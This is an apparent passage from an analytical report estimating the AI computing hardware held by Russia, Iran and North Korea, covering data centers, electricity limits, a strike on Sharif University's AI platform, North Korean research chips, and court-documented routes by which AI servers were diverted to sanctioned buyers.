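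Sber may build a much larger supercomputer. A source close to the bank told Vedomosti that it could invest at least 500 billion rubles (about $6 billion) in the project. Three other people in the electronics and IT industries knew of the plan, but Sber did not respond to the newspaper's questions. The sum is over eight times Bakulin's estimate for all AI servers sold in Russia in 2025. If Sber spent half the money on H100s at $50,000 each, it could buy around 62,000, three times the upper estimate for the country's current stock.

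It is doubtful that anyone could supply that many chips. Analysts say that Russian companies can buy chips through China or Central Asia, but Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive now in London, told the Wall Street Journal that "the crucial problem is buying them at scale". Sber already uses a mix of stockpiled Western GPUs, Chinese alternatives and Russian products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*, and the bank hopes to add Huawei's newer Ascend chips.

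A data center under construction in Balakovo, a town on the Volga with a nuclear power station, may house some of this hardware. Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of the lower house of parliament, who comes from the region, announced it in 2024. Sber again did not comment. The plan is for 3,000 racks by 2027, which the analyst Sergei Vilyanov said could hold 120,000 to 130,000 servers, roughly as many as Russia bought in 2024.

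That figure means little for AI, because it assumes more than 40 thin servers in each rack. An eight-GPU server takes up several times as much space and far more power. Yandex designed its Kaluga site for 3,800 racks and 63 megawatts, or about 16.6 kilowatts a rack. At the same density, Balakovo would need about 50 megawatts, which sets an upper limit on its chips:

50,000 kW ÷ 1.5 kW per H100 ≈ 33,000 H100s

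The actual number will depend on how many racks Sber gives to AI and which chips it can get.

### Electricity and building

Russian data centers used a total of about 2.6 gigawatts in April 2024, according to a Vedomosti report cited in Computer Weekly's *In conflict*. That would be enough to power 1.7 million H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each, 300 times T1's count. The 18,000 A100s in that count would need about 18 megawatts, or 0.7% of the total.

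The 2.6 gigawatts probably include more than ordinary data centers. Yandex called its Kaluga site its most powerful in Russia, but it would take 41 sites of that size, running at full design capacity, to use 2.6 gigawatts. In October 2024, Kaluga's grid connection was only 49 megawatts. The report gives no breakdown, but cryptocurrency mines would account for much of the difference, and small server rooms for some of the rest.

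Other gigawatt figures in the same debate refer to the electricity shortage around Moscow. A government energy plan forecasts a deficit there of 1.6 gigawatts in 2030 and 4.2 gigawatts in 2042, according to TechCentral.ie's *Russia shuts down 38 data centres due to energy crisis* (2026). Computer Weekly's lower figures of 0.56 and 3.15 gigawatts cover only the southern part of the Moscow region. Both sets of figures describe a shortfall for all electricity users, so they can't be compared with the 2.6 gigawatts.

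The shortage matters because about 75% of Russia's commercial data center capacity is in the Moscow region. Vedomosti reported that the region's data centers were around 95% full, with no more than 1,400 rack spaces free. New investors there often wait over a year for approval of a power connection. German Gref, Sber's chief executive, has said the bank needs a data center of at least 200 megawatts and ideally 300 to 400, several times the capacity of the Kaluga site.

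Building elsewhere is easier for a state bank than for a company that depends on loans. Interest rates have fallen from a peak of 21% to 14.25%, but a data center typically takes a decade to earn back its cost, and few commercial projects can afford such rates for that long. TechCentral.ie's headline overstates the result, because the 38 "data centres" are projects that developers suspended over three years, and most had probably never operated. Their combined value was 168.6 billion rubles. The number of projects under active construction, which is a better guide to new capacity, was 42 in mid-2026, and the volume of construction had fallen by more than 41% since May 2023. Fewer sites will therefore open in the next few years, even if chips become easier to buy.

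In August 2026 President Vladimir Putin gave the state the power to take over critical infrastructure that its owners had failed to protect against drones. Companies have since talked with the government about building data centers in "friendly" countries, according to Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. Those data centers would be out of the drones' reach, but the host governments could inspect or close them.

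### Sovereign AI and its critics

At a conference in November 2025, Putin called dependence on foreign AI systems unacceptable and ordered the creation of a central headquarters to direct the field. The government plans to spend over 70 billion rubles on AI by 2030 and to increase the power of Russian supercomputers tenfold. Ten times T1's count would be about 57,000 H100-equivalents, still less than Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. The 70 billion rubles is also small next to the plan attributed to Sber, so the state seems to be relying on its bank to pay for most of the hardware.

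Russian institutions disagree about how far the country lags in AI. Sberbank says that Russian developers trail American and Chinese ones by six to nine months and that chip imports are the main bottleneck. A government-linked centre at the Higher School of Economics puts the lag in generative AI at three to five years. The two estimates may differ because they measure different things. Some leading Russian models are adaptations of Chinese open-weight ones, and a company that starts from a recent Chinese model can offer a fairly modern product without being able to train one from scratch. Sberbank also has an interest in making its own models look competitive.

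Russian buyers may not need much computing power for training AI models. CNews Analytics interviewed large customers and manufacturers between July and September 2026 and found that most buyers wanted balanced systems for inference rather than the biggest GPU clusters (CNews, *Что происходит на российском рынке ИИ-инфраструктуры*, 2026).

The economist Aleksei Kiselev (2026) argues in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* that Russia is not competing in AI. He blames weak property rights, courts that depend on the state and the concentration of power in a small circle, and he thinks sanctions widened a gap that these had already opened. His evidence includes research spending that has barely changed as a share of the economy since 2010. He also points to Nebius, a company that Yandex's founder set up in the Netherlands, which signed a multibillion-dollar deal to supply Microsoft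 with AI computing. He argues that no firm based in Russia could have won that contract, partly because foreign clients would not trust the Russian state with their data.

The argument is persuasive about why Russia has no equivalent of OpenAI. It applies less to a state bank like Sber that wants a few tens of thousands of chips for its own use, because Sber doesn't need foreign clients or independent courts to run them. The supply of chips and electricity limits Sber more.

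## What AI computing does Iran have?

Iran has never published a count of its AI chips. It probably has between a few dozen and a thousand H100-equivalents, most likely near the lower end. The low estimate is based on hardware that Iranian institutions have described, and the high one on the money the state has set aside. Even a thousand would be a fifth of the low estimate for Russia.

Sharif University of Technology's *Iran AI Index 2024* (2024), which the Iranian presidency's science office supported, reports that its researchers could not measure the country's exact computing power. The index ranks Iran last of the five regional countries it compares for domestic computing and access to advanced processors, behind Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and Israel.

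### The national AI platform

The government's main project is a national AI platform, made up of servers and software on which ministries, universities and companies can run language models. Sharif University, Iran's leading engineering school, developed it with the office of Hossein Afshin, the vice president for science and technology. Officials showed a prototype on 15 March 2025 and promised the final version for March 2026, according to Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025). The platform is designed to keep working on the domestic network when Iran loses its connection to the global internet.

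The servers began operating in May 2025, and selected companies and universities got limited trial access that October, according to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *الهجمات تطاول أهم منصة للذكاء الاصطناعي في إيران* (2026). Hossein Asadi, Sharif's representative in the project, said in January 2026 that 50 to 60 organisations were using the platform. He estimated that one to two million people used it indirectly, for example through Iranian messaging apps. Internet shutdowns had pushed companies to switch from foreign services, and the hardware was close to its limits. The platform hosted more than 20 language models, including versions of the open-weight models Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek.

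Al-Araby Al-Jadeed puts the capacity of Iran's AI infrastructure at about 10 petaflops, or 10,000 trillion operations a second. It is unclear whether this covers the platform alone or the whole country. It is also unclear how precise the numbers in these operations are, which makes a large difference. The H100's rate of 989 trillion operations a second is for 16-bit numbers, and it falls to about 67 trillion for 64-bit numbers, the usual standard for supercomputers:

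At 16 bits: 10,000 ÷ 989 ≈ 10 H100s

At 64 bits: 10,000 ÷ 67 ≈ 150 H100s

The lower result is more likely because other Iranian centers seem to report speeds at 16-bit precision. For example, Isfahan University of Technology's *The NHPCC* claims 2.24 petaflops for a cluster with 16 Nvidia V100s, a chip from 2017. Those chips would provide about 2 petaflops at 16 bits but only about 0.12 at 64 bits.

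The platform's network is a reason to doubt the lower figure. In April 2025, engineers started up a 400-gigabit network to link the platform's servers, but ten H100s would fit in two servers, which hardly need such a network. Either the engineers expected to add many more servers, or the platform was already larger than the 16-bit calculation suggests.

### The promised GPU farms

Officials have also announced data centers that they call GPU farms. In December 2024 Afshin said that Iran would open its first GPU data center in 2025, but Data Center Dynamics noted that he did not say which chips it would use. On 17 February 2025 one of his assistants promised three farms by June, according to ANA's *Iran to Launch 3 GPU Farms to Develop AI* (2025). The first would open at a university in May, and another, on Kish Island in the Persian Gulf, would serve the oil industry.

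In June, Iran fought a 12-day war with Israel. Two months later, Afshin said the government had obtained the equipment and hoped to have all the GPUs running by late September. He said there might be "a slight delay due to the country's circumstances" (Iran Daily, *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September*). ANA's *VP: Iran to Launch GPU Farm by October* (2025) gives the date as early October.

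There seems to be no public report that the national farm ever opened, and officials have not said how many chips they bought. The first of the three farms may have opened under another name, since the national platform's servers at Sharif started running in May 2025, when a university was due to get one of the farms. There is no similar sign that the other two opened.

Afshin has also announced the Sahand National Project, a plan to make chips in Iran. According to Recorded Future's *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025), the project aims to produce very pure silicon wafers, and satellite images show a large new building next to a silica plant in the area. Wafers are only the raw material for chips, so Iran would still need an advanced chip factory to turn them into accelerators, and sanctions prevent it from buying the tools for one.

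### How much money Iran has allotted

Iranian leaders have talked about much larger sums for AI than they have allotted. A national roadmap set a goal of $8 billion in investment, and early statements mentioned $20 billion, but The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips* reported in December 2025 that the government had earmarked only $115 million.

The $115 million figure closely matches a decision that Recorded Future describes. In January 2025 the National Development Fund, which is separate from the government's budget, agreed to give $15.6 million to AI projects at universities and private research centers and to lend another $100 million. If this is the source, most of the money is loans.

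Other reported budgets include $50 million, $83 million and $100 million, some of which may describe the same money. Actual spending seems to have been much lower. Sharif's index estimates that the public and private sectors had invested about $10 million in AI by 2024, including infrastructure, data and software. According to the same index, investment since 2012 in companies that provide AI hardware and cloud computing totaled $1.3 million in Iran, compared with $17.1 million in Turkey and $971 million in the United Arab Emirates.

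Sanctions reduce what this money can buy. According to The National, Iranian buyers have paid three times the world price for GPUs on gray markets. If an H100 with its share of a server costs $40,000 elsewhere, an Iranian buyer would pay about $120,000. The fund's grants and loans could then buy at most:

$115.6 million ÷ $120,000 ≈ 960 H100s

This is the basis for the upper estimate of a thousand, which is generous because the fund's money was for AI projects in general, not just chips. The $10 million in Sharif's index would have bought only about 80 H100s. However, the armed forces could have bought chips with their own budgets, and those purchases would not appear in any of these figures.

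### University and company clusters

Iran's best-known supercomputer is Simorgh, which Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran unveiled in 2021. HPCwire's *Iran Launches Simorgh Supercomputer* (2021) reports a claimed speed of 1 petaflop and a cost of about $4.5 million. The state news agency said some of the hardware came from abroad but did not say where. Data Center Dynamics' *Iran launches its most powerful supercomputer built with black market tech* traced that hardware to the black market.

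In October 2025, the center that runs Simorgh claimed to be the only public provider in Iran of Nvidia H200s, which are much newer than Simorgh's chips (Amirkabir University of Technology's *The High Performance Computing Research Center (HPCRC)* (2025)). The H200 reached the market in 2024, so if the claim is true, at least a few of Nvidia's better chips got to Iran within about a year and a half. The center does not say how many it has, and a single eight-GPU server would be enough to make the claim true.

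The center also says it has 60% of Iran's market for high-performance computing services. Simorgh's hall had 42 racks when it opened, with room for 84, according to the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company's *Iran inaugurates national "Simorgh" supercomputer*. If a center of roughly that size leads the market, the market must be small.

Other universities have less. The University of Qom's *High Performance and Cloud Computing Center @ UQ* (2026) advertises a service with two Nvidia A40s, which together have about a third of the computing power of one H100.

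| Operator | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Sharif University (national platform, before April 2026) | Models unknown, about 10 petaflops | 10 to 150 |
| Amirkabir University of Technology | H200s, number unknown | 8 for each full server |
| Isfahan University of Technology | 16 V100s | 2 |
| University of Qom | 2 A40s | 0.3 |

One reported site would be far larger than any of these. According to CircleID's *Iran Nears Completion of Internet Kill Switch Amid Protests, Says Iran International*, sources told the broadcaster Iran International that a 400-rack data center lies beneath the headquarters of the technology company Fanap, near Tehran. Allegedly, Huawei secretly supplied the equipment and smugglers brought it into Iran in 24 containers. Huawei did not respond to questions about this. The reported cost was between $700 million and $1 billion, several times Iran's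 known AI budgets.

If the site exists and has 10 kilowatts for each rack, its power supply could support up to about 2,700 H100s. It probably holds few accelerators, because it is reportedly meant to keep banking, payments and public services running while the country is cut off from the global internet, and ordinary servers can do that. Iran International, which reported the site, opposes the Iranian government and relied on unnamed sources, and nobody seems to have confirmed its account independently.

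Like some Russian developers, Iranian companies mostly adapt models that others have trained. The developer Part AI, for example, has published Persian versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Recorded Future found several Iranian companies offering chatbots but could not tell whether any had trained its own model.

### The effect of power cuts

Iran's unreliable electricity supply makes large data centers harder to run. Mohammed Soliman, a technology analyst at the Middle East Institute, told The National that Iran has oil and gas but lacks the steady power, modern grid and cooling that such sites need. The war in 2026 made the power shortage worse. Iran generates most of its electricity from gas, and Iran International has since reported that the country was entering winter having lost a third of its gas capacity.

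Iran's grid is a serious obstacle to training a large model but not to running one, because power cuts do much less harm to small clusters. An ordinary diesel generator can supply the 20 kilowatts that 16 H100s need. A 10-megawatt site would need about 11,000 litres of diesel to get through a four-hour cut, and any cut the generators didn't cover would interrupt training. Large data centers would also have to compete for power with homes, factories and cryptocurrency mines.

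### The strike on Sharif University

Early on 6 April 2026, about five weeks into the US-Israeli war with Iran, an airstrike hit the Information and Communication Technology Center at Sharif University. In an open letter, Sharif University of Technology (2026) blamed the United States and Israel and said the strike had destroyed servers and research data collected over decades. The first vice president, Mohammad Reza Aref, said the attackers used bunker-busting bombs. There were no deaths, according to Bernama's *US, Israel Attack Another University in Tehran* (2026).

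Associated Press reporters visited the campus that day. Mohammed Vesal, an economics professor, told them the strike had severely damaged the university's digital infrastructure and all its web services were down (Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran's Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026)). Their report did not mention the AI platform. Iranian sources linked the strike to the platform, starting with the Fars news agency, which said the damaged data center supported the platform and thousands of other services.

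In June Emadeddin Fatemizadeh, who runs the secretariat of the government's AI development office, confirmed that the strike had damaged the platform's hardware and put it out of service. He said that all the platform's GPUs had been in use before the attack (IRIB's *احیای سکوی ملی هوش مصنوعی با معماری جدید* (2026)). He did not say how many GPUs there were or whether any could be repaired. The software survived because the developers had several backups. He described its first version as almost final, which suggests that the developers had missed the March deadline for the full release.

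There is fairly good evidence that the strike stopped the platform, because Fatemizadeh admitted the loss of equipment that his own government had promoted. The extent of the damage is less certain. The university was asking foreign academics to condemn the attack, so it had a reason to emphasise its losses, and nobody has published an independent inspection of the servers.

Israel had said it would attack alleged military infrastructure at Iranian universities, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). Business Today's *Why Iran's Elite Sharif University of Technology got bombed* (2026) cites reports that computing for military AI research may have been the target, but notes that Israel had published no detailed evidence. Vesal's description of Sharif as "a purely academic institution" is hard to accept because the European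 Union, Britain and Japan have sanctioned the university over military and missile projects, but the sanctions don't show that the military used the AI platform.

If the platform had about ten H100-equivalents, Iran could replace them for around $1.2 million, even at three times the world price. At that price, replacing 150 would cost about $18 million, more than the grants the National Development Fund approved for AI projects nationwide.

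### Capacity in late 2026

After the strike, the government turned to private companies for computing power. Tehran Times' *National AI platform to be redeveloped* reports that officials wanted to restore the platform's earlier capacity with a more resilient design. On 20 June, eleven weeks after the strike, Afshin said the platform was back in service, according to ILNA's *سکوی هوش مصنوعی به مدار خدمت بازگشت* (2026). ILNA did not report which chips it was using. Fatemizadeh had said existing projects would get access first, so the platform may have returned with only part of its earlier capacity.

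At the end of November, the government exhibited the platform in Tehran along with seven AI assistants for officials, including one for the president. Most of the systems were still in testing, according to Tehran Times' *AI expo opens to showcase domestic capabilities, promote technology use in governance*. Around the same time, Aref said Iran could become one of the world's top ten countries in AI before the current government leaves office (Vestnik Kavkaza's *Иран намерен войти в десятку мировых лидеров в сфере ИИ* (2026)). The earlier target was 2032.

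Soliman expects Iran to obtain only "small batches of legacy chips". The public evidence supports him on quantity, since every university cluster with a published chip count has 16 GPUs or fewer. The evidence on the chips' age is less clear, because Amirkabir University claims to have H200s. The official claims are most credible about the platform, which had named users and a working service before the strike. They are unreliable on how fast Iran's computing is growing, because officials repeatedly missed their own deadlines and never published a chip count.

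Before the strike, officials planned to increase capacity to 300–400 petaflops in 2026 with the help of private companies. If measured at 16-bit precision, that would equal about 300 to 400 H100s, or 40 to 50 standard servers. By the end of November, there was no public sign that the companies had delivered the extra capacity.

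## What AI computing does North Korea have?

The AI chips that outsiders have identified in North Korea together have about a tenth of the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The country surely has more. It would not be surprising if its universities, ministries and companies had a thousand old graphics cards between them, which would be equivalent to about 20 H100s. Nobody has published an estimate of the total, and there is less evidence to base one on than there is for Russia or Iran.

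### The chips in North Korean papers

Most of what outsiders know comes from North Korean scientists' publications. In June 2026 the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a think tank affiliated with South Korea's intelligence service, released a study of AI papers that North Koreans had published in international journals between 2023 and 2026. The study focused on speech AI and the equipment used in the experiments. The papers came from researchers at Kim Il Sung University, the State Academy of Sciences and the University of Sciences.

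The study found three American chips, according to *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡* (Luo, 2026): the Tesla P100, an Nvidia server chip; the GeForce RTX 2070, an Nvidia card for gaming PCs; and the Snapdragon 820, a Qualcomm smartphone processor. All three went on sale between 2016 and 2018. INSS concluded that North Korea can build AI for specific tasks, such as recognising faces, synthesising speech and tracking objects in video. It inferred that the laboratories have at least small servers and consumer cards for repeating experiments, but not necessarily large AI infrastructure. The phone chip suggests that some researchers are already testing their models on small devices.

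According to a second INSS paper, published on 26 November, a 2022 paper from Kim Il Sung University used four Nvidia Titan Xp cards, and a 2025 paper from the State Academy of Sciences used one P100 (Park, 2026, *INSS "북한 AI '지혜의 샘', 해외모델 개조했을 것"*). Daily NK, a Seoul-based outlet with sources inside the country, reported a few years ago that laboratories at Kim Il Sung University had GTX 980 cards from 2014. It also described a licence-plate reader whose developers had apparently trained it on ordinary processors because they lacked good graphics cards.

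Nvidia released the RTX 2070, a cheap gaming card, ten months after the Security Council adopted Resolution 2397, so if the card was in North Korea, someone broke the UN ban on computer hardware to get it there. The older chips could have arrived before the resolution, although US export controls already applied to them.

### What these chips can run

| Chip | Released | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory speed (gigabytes a second) | Computing rate (trillion operations a second) | H100-equivalents |
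|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 980 | 2014 | 4 | 224 | 5 | 0.005 |
| Tesla P100 | 2016 | 16 | 732 | 20 | 0.02 |
| Titan Xp | 2017 | 12 | 548 | 12 | 0.01 |
| RTX 2070 | 2018 | 8 | 448 | 30 | 0.03 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 | 3,350 | 989 | 1 |

These are approximate figures from Nvidia's specifications. The rates are for 16-bit numbers, except those for the GTX 980 and the Titan Xp, which are for 32-bit numbers because these chips are no faster at 16 bits. The figure of a tenth of an H100 is based on four Titan Xps, one P100 and one RTX 2070, which can together do about 98 trillion operations a second.

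The old chips compare better on memory than on computing rate, and for running a finished language model, memory matters more. To produce each token, a chip has to read all of the model's parameters from its memory, so the memory speed divided by the size of the model gives a ceiling on tokens per second. An open-weight model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, too much for an RTX 2070. Users can compress the parameters to 4 bits, at some cost in accuracy, and the model then takes up 4 gigabytes:

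RTX 2070: 448 ÷ 4 ≈ 110 tokens a second

H100: 3,350 ÷ 4 ≈ 840 tokens a second

Actual speeds are lower, but even a quarter of the first figure is faster than most people read. The 70-billion-parameter model described earlier would take up 35 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Three P100s could hold it and produce at most about 20 tokens a second for a single user. A model with a trillion parameters would need more than 30 P100s, and the service would be slow.

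Training a language model from scratch on such chips is hardly possible. Take a small one with 3 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text:

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²² operations

Four Titan Xps working at 40% of their rated speed would need about 29 years to train a chatbot, which is consistent with INSS's estimate of several decades on four old cards. One standard server with eight H100s would take about 66 days.

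Adapting someone else's trained model is much easier. The same four cards would need about a day to train it on 100 million tokens of new text, if the developers saved memory by adjusting only a small part of the model. This approach is generally called transfer learning, and 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) identified a 2023 paper on it by Ri Jong Hyok, a researcher at Kim Il Sung University. The report warned that North Korea could adapt a foreign civilian model for military use, for example by retraining an aerial object-detection system on pictures of military targets.

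### What published papers leave out

Published papers give only a lower limit on North Korea's computing hardware, because scientists may not have used the best machine available for their experiments. Researchers who had trained a model on smuggled H100s would also have good reason not to disclose it in an international journal. Weapons laboratories and hacking units publish little or nothing, so the INSS method could miss the country's best hardware.

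The papers could also make North Korea's stock look larger than it is. Some North Korean scientists co-author papers with foreign colleagues, who may have run the experiments on their own machines. The P100 in the June study could also well be the same card as the one in the State Academy's 2025 paper.

Iran's known AI budgets gave a rough ceiling on its purchases, but there is no such ceiling for North Korea. Kim Sang-bae's *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence* cites the country's hack of Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and the United States is trying to seize $1.2 billion linked to that theft. At the $120,000 that an Iranian buyer might pay for an H100, $1.2 billion would buy 10,000. Satellites could probably find a site with that many, but not one with a few dozen.

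### The Fountain of Wisdom chatbot

In November 2026 North Korean television showed the country's first publicly named chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom. The AI Technology Research Institute at Kim Il Sung University developed it with Phurunhanul, a trading company that also sells smartphones. The chatbot answers questions in Korean and English, but only about science and technology. A classifier sorts the questions before they reach the language model, and an on-screen notice tells users not to ask about social or political matters.

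A banner at the exhibition where the developers presented it called the model "our style", a phrase that usually means North Koreans made something themselves. 38 North doubts this and thinks the developers probably started from an open-weight model such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, according to New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom*. INSS came to the same conclusion, partly because four old cards could not have trained such a system. The only model INSS believes North Koreans trained from scratch is a small one that helps recognise handwriting.

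That argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that the university has only the hardware described in its papers. A single smuggled H100 server could train a small chatbot. INSS also points to the classifier and the notice, which would make sense if the model still contained foreign text that its developers couldn't remove, including South Korean web pages. INSS concedes that a home-made model might have the same filters. Still, the conclusion is probably right, because even a laboratory with good chips would save months of work by starting from a free model.

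The developers have not disclosed what the chatbot runs on. 38 North expects that it runs locally on a closed network, and notes that some open-weight models work on modest PCs. It is also unclear how well the chatbot works. INSS noticed that it was missing from the exhibition's list of the ten best IT products, which may mean that it isn't finished.

INSS concludes from the chatbot that governments need to rethink sanctions focused on keeping chips out, because North Korea can build conversational AI without advanced chips and no export control covers open-weight models. This is a fair point about small models, but chip controls still make it hard for North Korea to train its own models or to offer a large one to many users at once.

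### Who does the research

North Korea has worked on AI since the 1990s, and its computer Go program won several world championships. According to 38 North, the government set up an Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, which has been part of the Ministry of Information Industry since 2021. Many universities have introduced AI programmes since 2018, and Kim Il Sung University turned its information science faculty into the AI Technology Research Institute in July 2025. Lee (2026), in *北, 올해 '최우수 정보기술' 10개 선정...인공지능(AI) 두각*, reports that when the state selected the ten best IT organisations of 2026, it highlighted work on AI, cloud computing and electronic payments, and that the winners included Kim Il Sung University and Kim Chaek University of Technology. A cloud system implies that the country has shared servers, but these may not contain accelerators.

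North Korea's Mangyongdae Information Technology Corporation launched two phones in 2020 that it said could recognise faces, voices and fingerprints with neural networks. The Yalu River Technology Development Company advertises surveillance cameras that also use neural networks. Such products need little computing power once their models are trained.

Choi Hyun-kyu, a specialist on North Korean science at a South Korean state research institute, disputes the common view that the country lacks the electricity, data centers and staff to develop AI. He calls it a "resource-constrained fast follower" that takes foreign open-source models and makes them lighter, according to Money Today's *세계대회 휩쓸었던 PC바둑 개발자도 있다...북한 AI 기술에 '깜짝'* (2026). His examples include a weather-forecasting system whose developers claim to have cut errors by 20 to 30%, and Ryongma 1.0, a planned rival to ChatGPT. He accepts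 that North Korea can't compete in building very large models and that outsiders still need to verify its performance claims.

### Military work and Research Center 227

A 2022 article in the North Korean journal *Information Science* gives a rare view of military research. According to 38 North, Ri Jong Hyok and a colleague used trial and error to train a program to fight simulated battles. They rewarded it for winning, for hitting the enemy with a larger share of the artillery shells it fired, and for surviving longer. A simple simulation like this can run on one graphics card.

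South Korea's intelligence service told lawmakers in October 2026 that North Korea had created a body to oversee defence AI (Song 2026, *국정원 "北, 국방 AI 기술 육성 총괄조직 신설"*). The public account comes from one lawmaker, Yoo Young-ha, and includes no details of the body's equipment. Kim Sang-bae writes that North Korea reportedly uses old server GPUs, consumer cards and phone processors to analyse reconnaissance images, track targets and control drones. The hardware he lists matches the INSS findings, but the papers show these chips being used only in research, not in military service.

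The claim that North Korea has a dedicated center for AI hacking depends on a single anonymous source, who told Daily NK that the country's leader had ordered the military intelligence agency in late February 2025 to set up "Research Center 227" in Pyongyang. SC Media's *North Korea launches hacking hub focused on artificial intelligence* repeats the claim and says the center has at least 90 staff and works around the clock. Michael Barnhart, an investigator at the American security company DTEX, also mentioned a "Unit 227" in Kim Jung-woo's interview *북한 해커, AI와 결합해 더 정교해져*, but he was referring to reports about it and offered no separate evidence. The center may well exist, but none of these accounts mentions chips, so they don't help estimate North Korea's computing power.

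### Electricity

North Korea's power shortage would be a serious problem for a large data center. *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략* (Yoon, 2025) lists energy, hardware and the lack of data on the country's closed network among the structural limits on its AI. INSS found that North Korean researchers have long favored algorithms that need little power and data, according to MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025).

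The electricity shortage hardly affects the kind of equipment in the papers, since four Titan Xps draw only about 1 kilowatt. As in Iran, a diesel generator could power a small cluster of H100s, but a site with 10,000 would constantly divert about 15 megawatts from factories and homes.

### What Russia may have added

Russia and North Korea agreed in June 2024 to cooperate fully in science and technology, including AI, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. The AI institute at Kim Il Sung University has said it sends students and researchers to Russia and elsewhere, Kim A-young reports in *그림으로 보는 챗GPT?*. Security Council Resolution 2321 of 2016 prohibits scientific cooperation with North Korea, but Russia seems to be ignoring it.

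There is no public evidence that Russia has sent North Korea AI accelerators. A monitoring team that several governments set up outside the UN concluded in May 2025 that Russia had supplied short-range air defence systems and electronic warfare equipment since November 2024. Kim Sang-bae cites this finding and a think-tank report that North Korea might learn to mass-produce long-range drones by sending workers to a Russian factory. He describes Russia's contribution as military equipment and experience, and does not mention AI chips.

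This silence is weak evidence, because a server with eight H100s fits in one crate and no UN panel is looking for it. Russia could also give away enough chips to matter, since a hundred H100s would be less than 2% of T1's count for Russia but a thousand times the computing power identified in North Korea. The better reason to doubt such a gift is that Russia is itself short of chips and buys them largely through China and Hong Kong. North Koreans can buy there directly, and INSS thinks they get their chips through a network centred on China, with shipping and finance in Southeast Asia.

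Russia has probably helped more by training people. A North Korean student at a Russian university could learn to run a modern cluster and might be able to use one there. China offers similar opportunities. 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) looked at AI papers that North Koreans wrote with foreigners. *Despite ban, North Korea's global AI collaborations grow* reports that several of the Chinese universities involved are on a US trade blacklist because of links to the Chinese military, though the study found "no indication" that the joint work had led directly to military applications.

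## How do AI chips reach sanctioned states?

In most documented cases, a manufacturer ships servers containing AI chips to a company in a country that faces fewer restrictions, in a sale that appears lawful. That company or a later owner then sends them on to a forbidden buyer. The best-documented delivery to any of the three sanctioned states went from India to Russia in 2024, and it may have contained more AI computing power than T1 later counted in all of Russia. Investigators have published far more about smuggling to China, where Russian, Iranian and North Korean buyers can also look for chips.

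### Routes described in court records

The records of five US prosecutions over Nvidia equipment bound for China describe companies that appeared legitimate, stops in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, 2026).

Smugglers often use front companies to hide the real buyer. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a Florida case in which prosecutors allege that two men set up a fake realty company in Tampa and used it to ship 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s.

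Smugglers may also name a false end user, a company that they claim will operate the chips itself. In another case that Gerut describes, three people allegedly used buyers in Thailand as cover for an order of 750 servers, worth $170 million, in October 2023. Six hundred of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. When one of the three drafted a pitch that mentioned Chinese customers, a partner allegedly replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." A company's compliance checks stopped the purchase, and a second order, for 500 servers, also failed.

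The largest prosecution so far concerns servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion of these servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million of them went on to China. They accuse a senior Supermicro executive and two associates of fabricating documents and staging bogus equipment for audits. The executive has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself.

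Chips can also disappear after a genuine delivery. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites covered only about 86,000, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). This doesn't prove that anyone smuggled the other roughly 50,000, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Companies that supply Russia with ordinary chips for weapons use similar methods. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Aim at Third-Country Sanctions Evaders and Russian Producers* (2024) describes a Turkish company that falsified the end use of equipment at least once, and a group of Hong Kong companies linked to the supplier Sinno Electronics. Twice, a new company in the group registered a week before the United States blacklisted an existing one, so blacklisting one company may not interrupt the trade for long.

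### The Indian shipments to Russia

Between April and August 2024, Shreya Life Sciences, a Mumbai company that makes generic medicines, exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers, the PowerEdge XE9680, to Russia. The servers were worth $300 million. Bloomberg found the shipments in data from two trade-tracking firms and reported them on 27 October in *An Indian Pharma Firm Is Sending Nvidia Chips to Russia at War* (2024), which The Edge Malaysia (2024) republished in full. The data included specifications for 998 of the servers, all of which contained Nvidia H100s.

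Shipping documents list Malaysia as the country of origin for at least 834 of the servers. India imported 1,407 servers of the same model from Malaysia between March and August, so more than half of them seem to have gone on to Russia. A Dell subsidiary in India ordered the imports from the Singapore branch of another Dell subsidiary. Dell said it stopped selling in Russia in February 2022 and requires resellers to obey export controls. The published records don't show whether anyone at Dell knew where the servers would end up.

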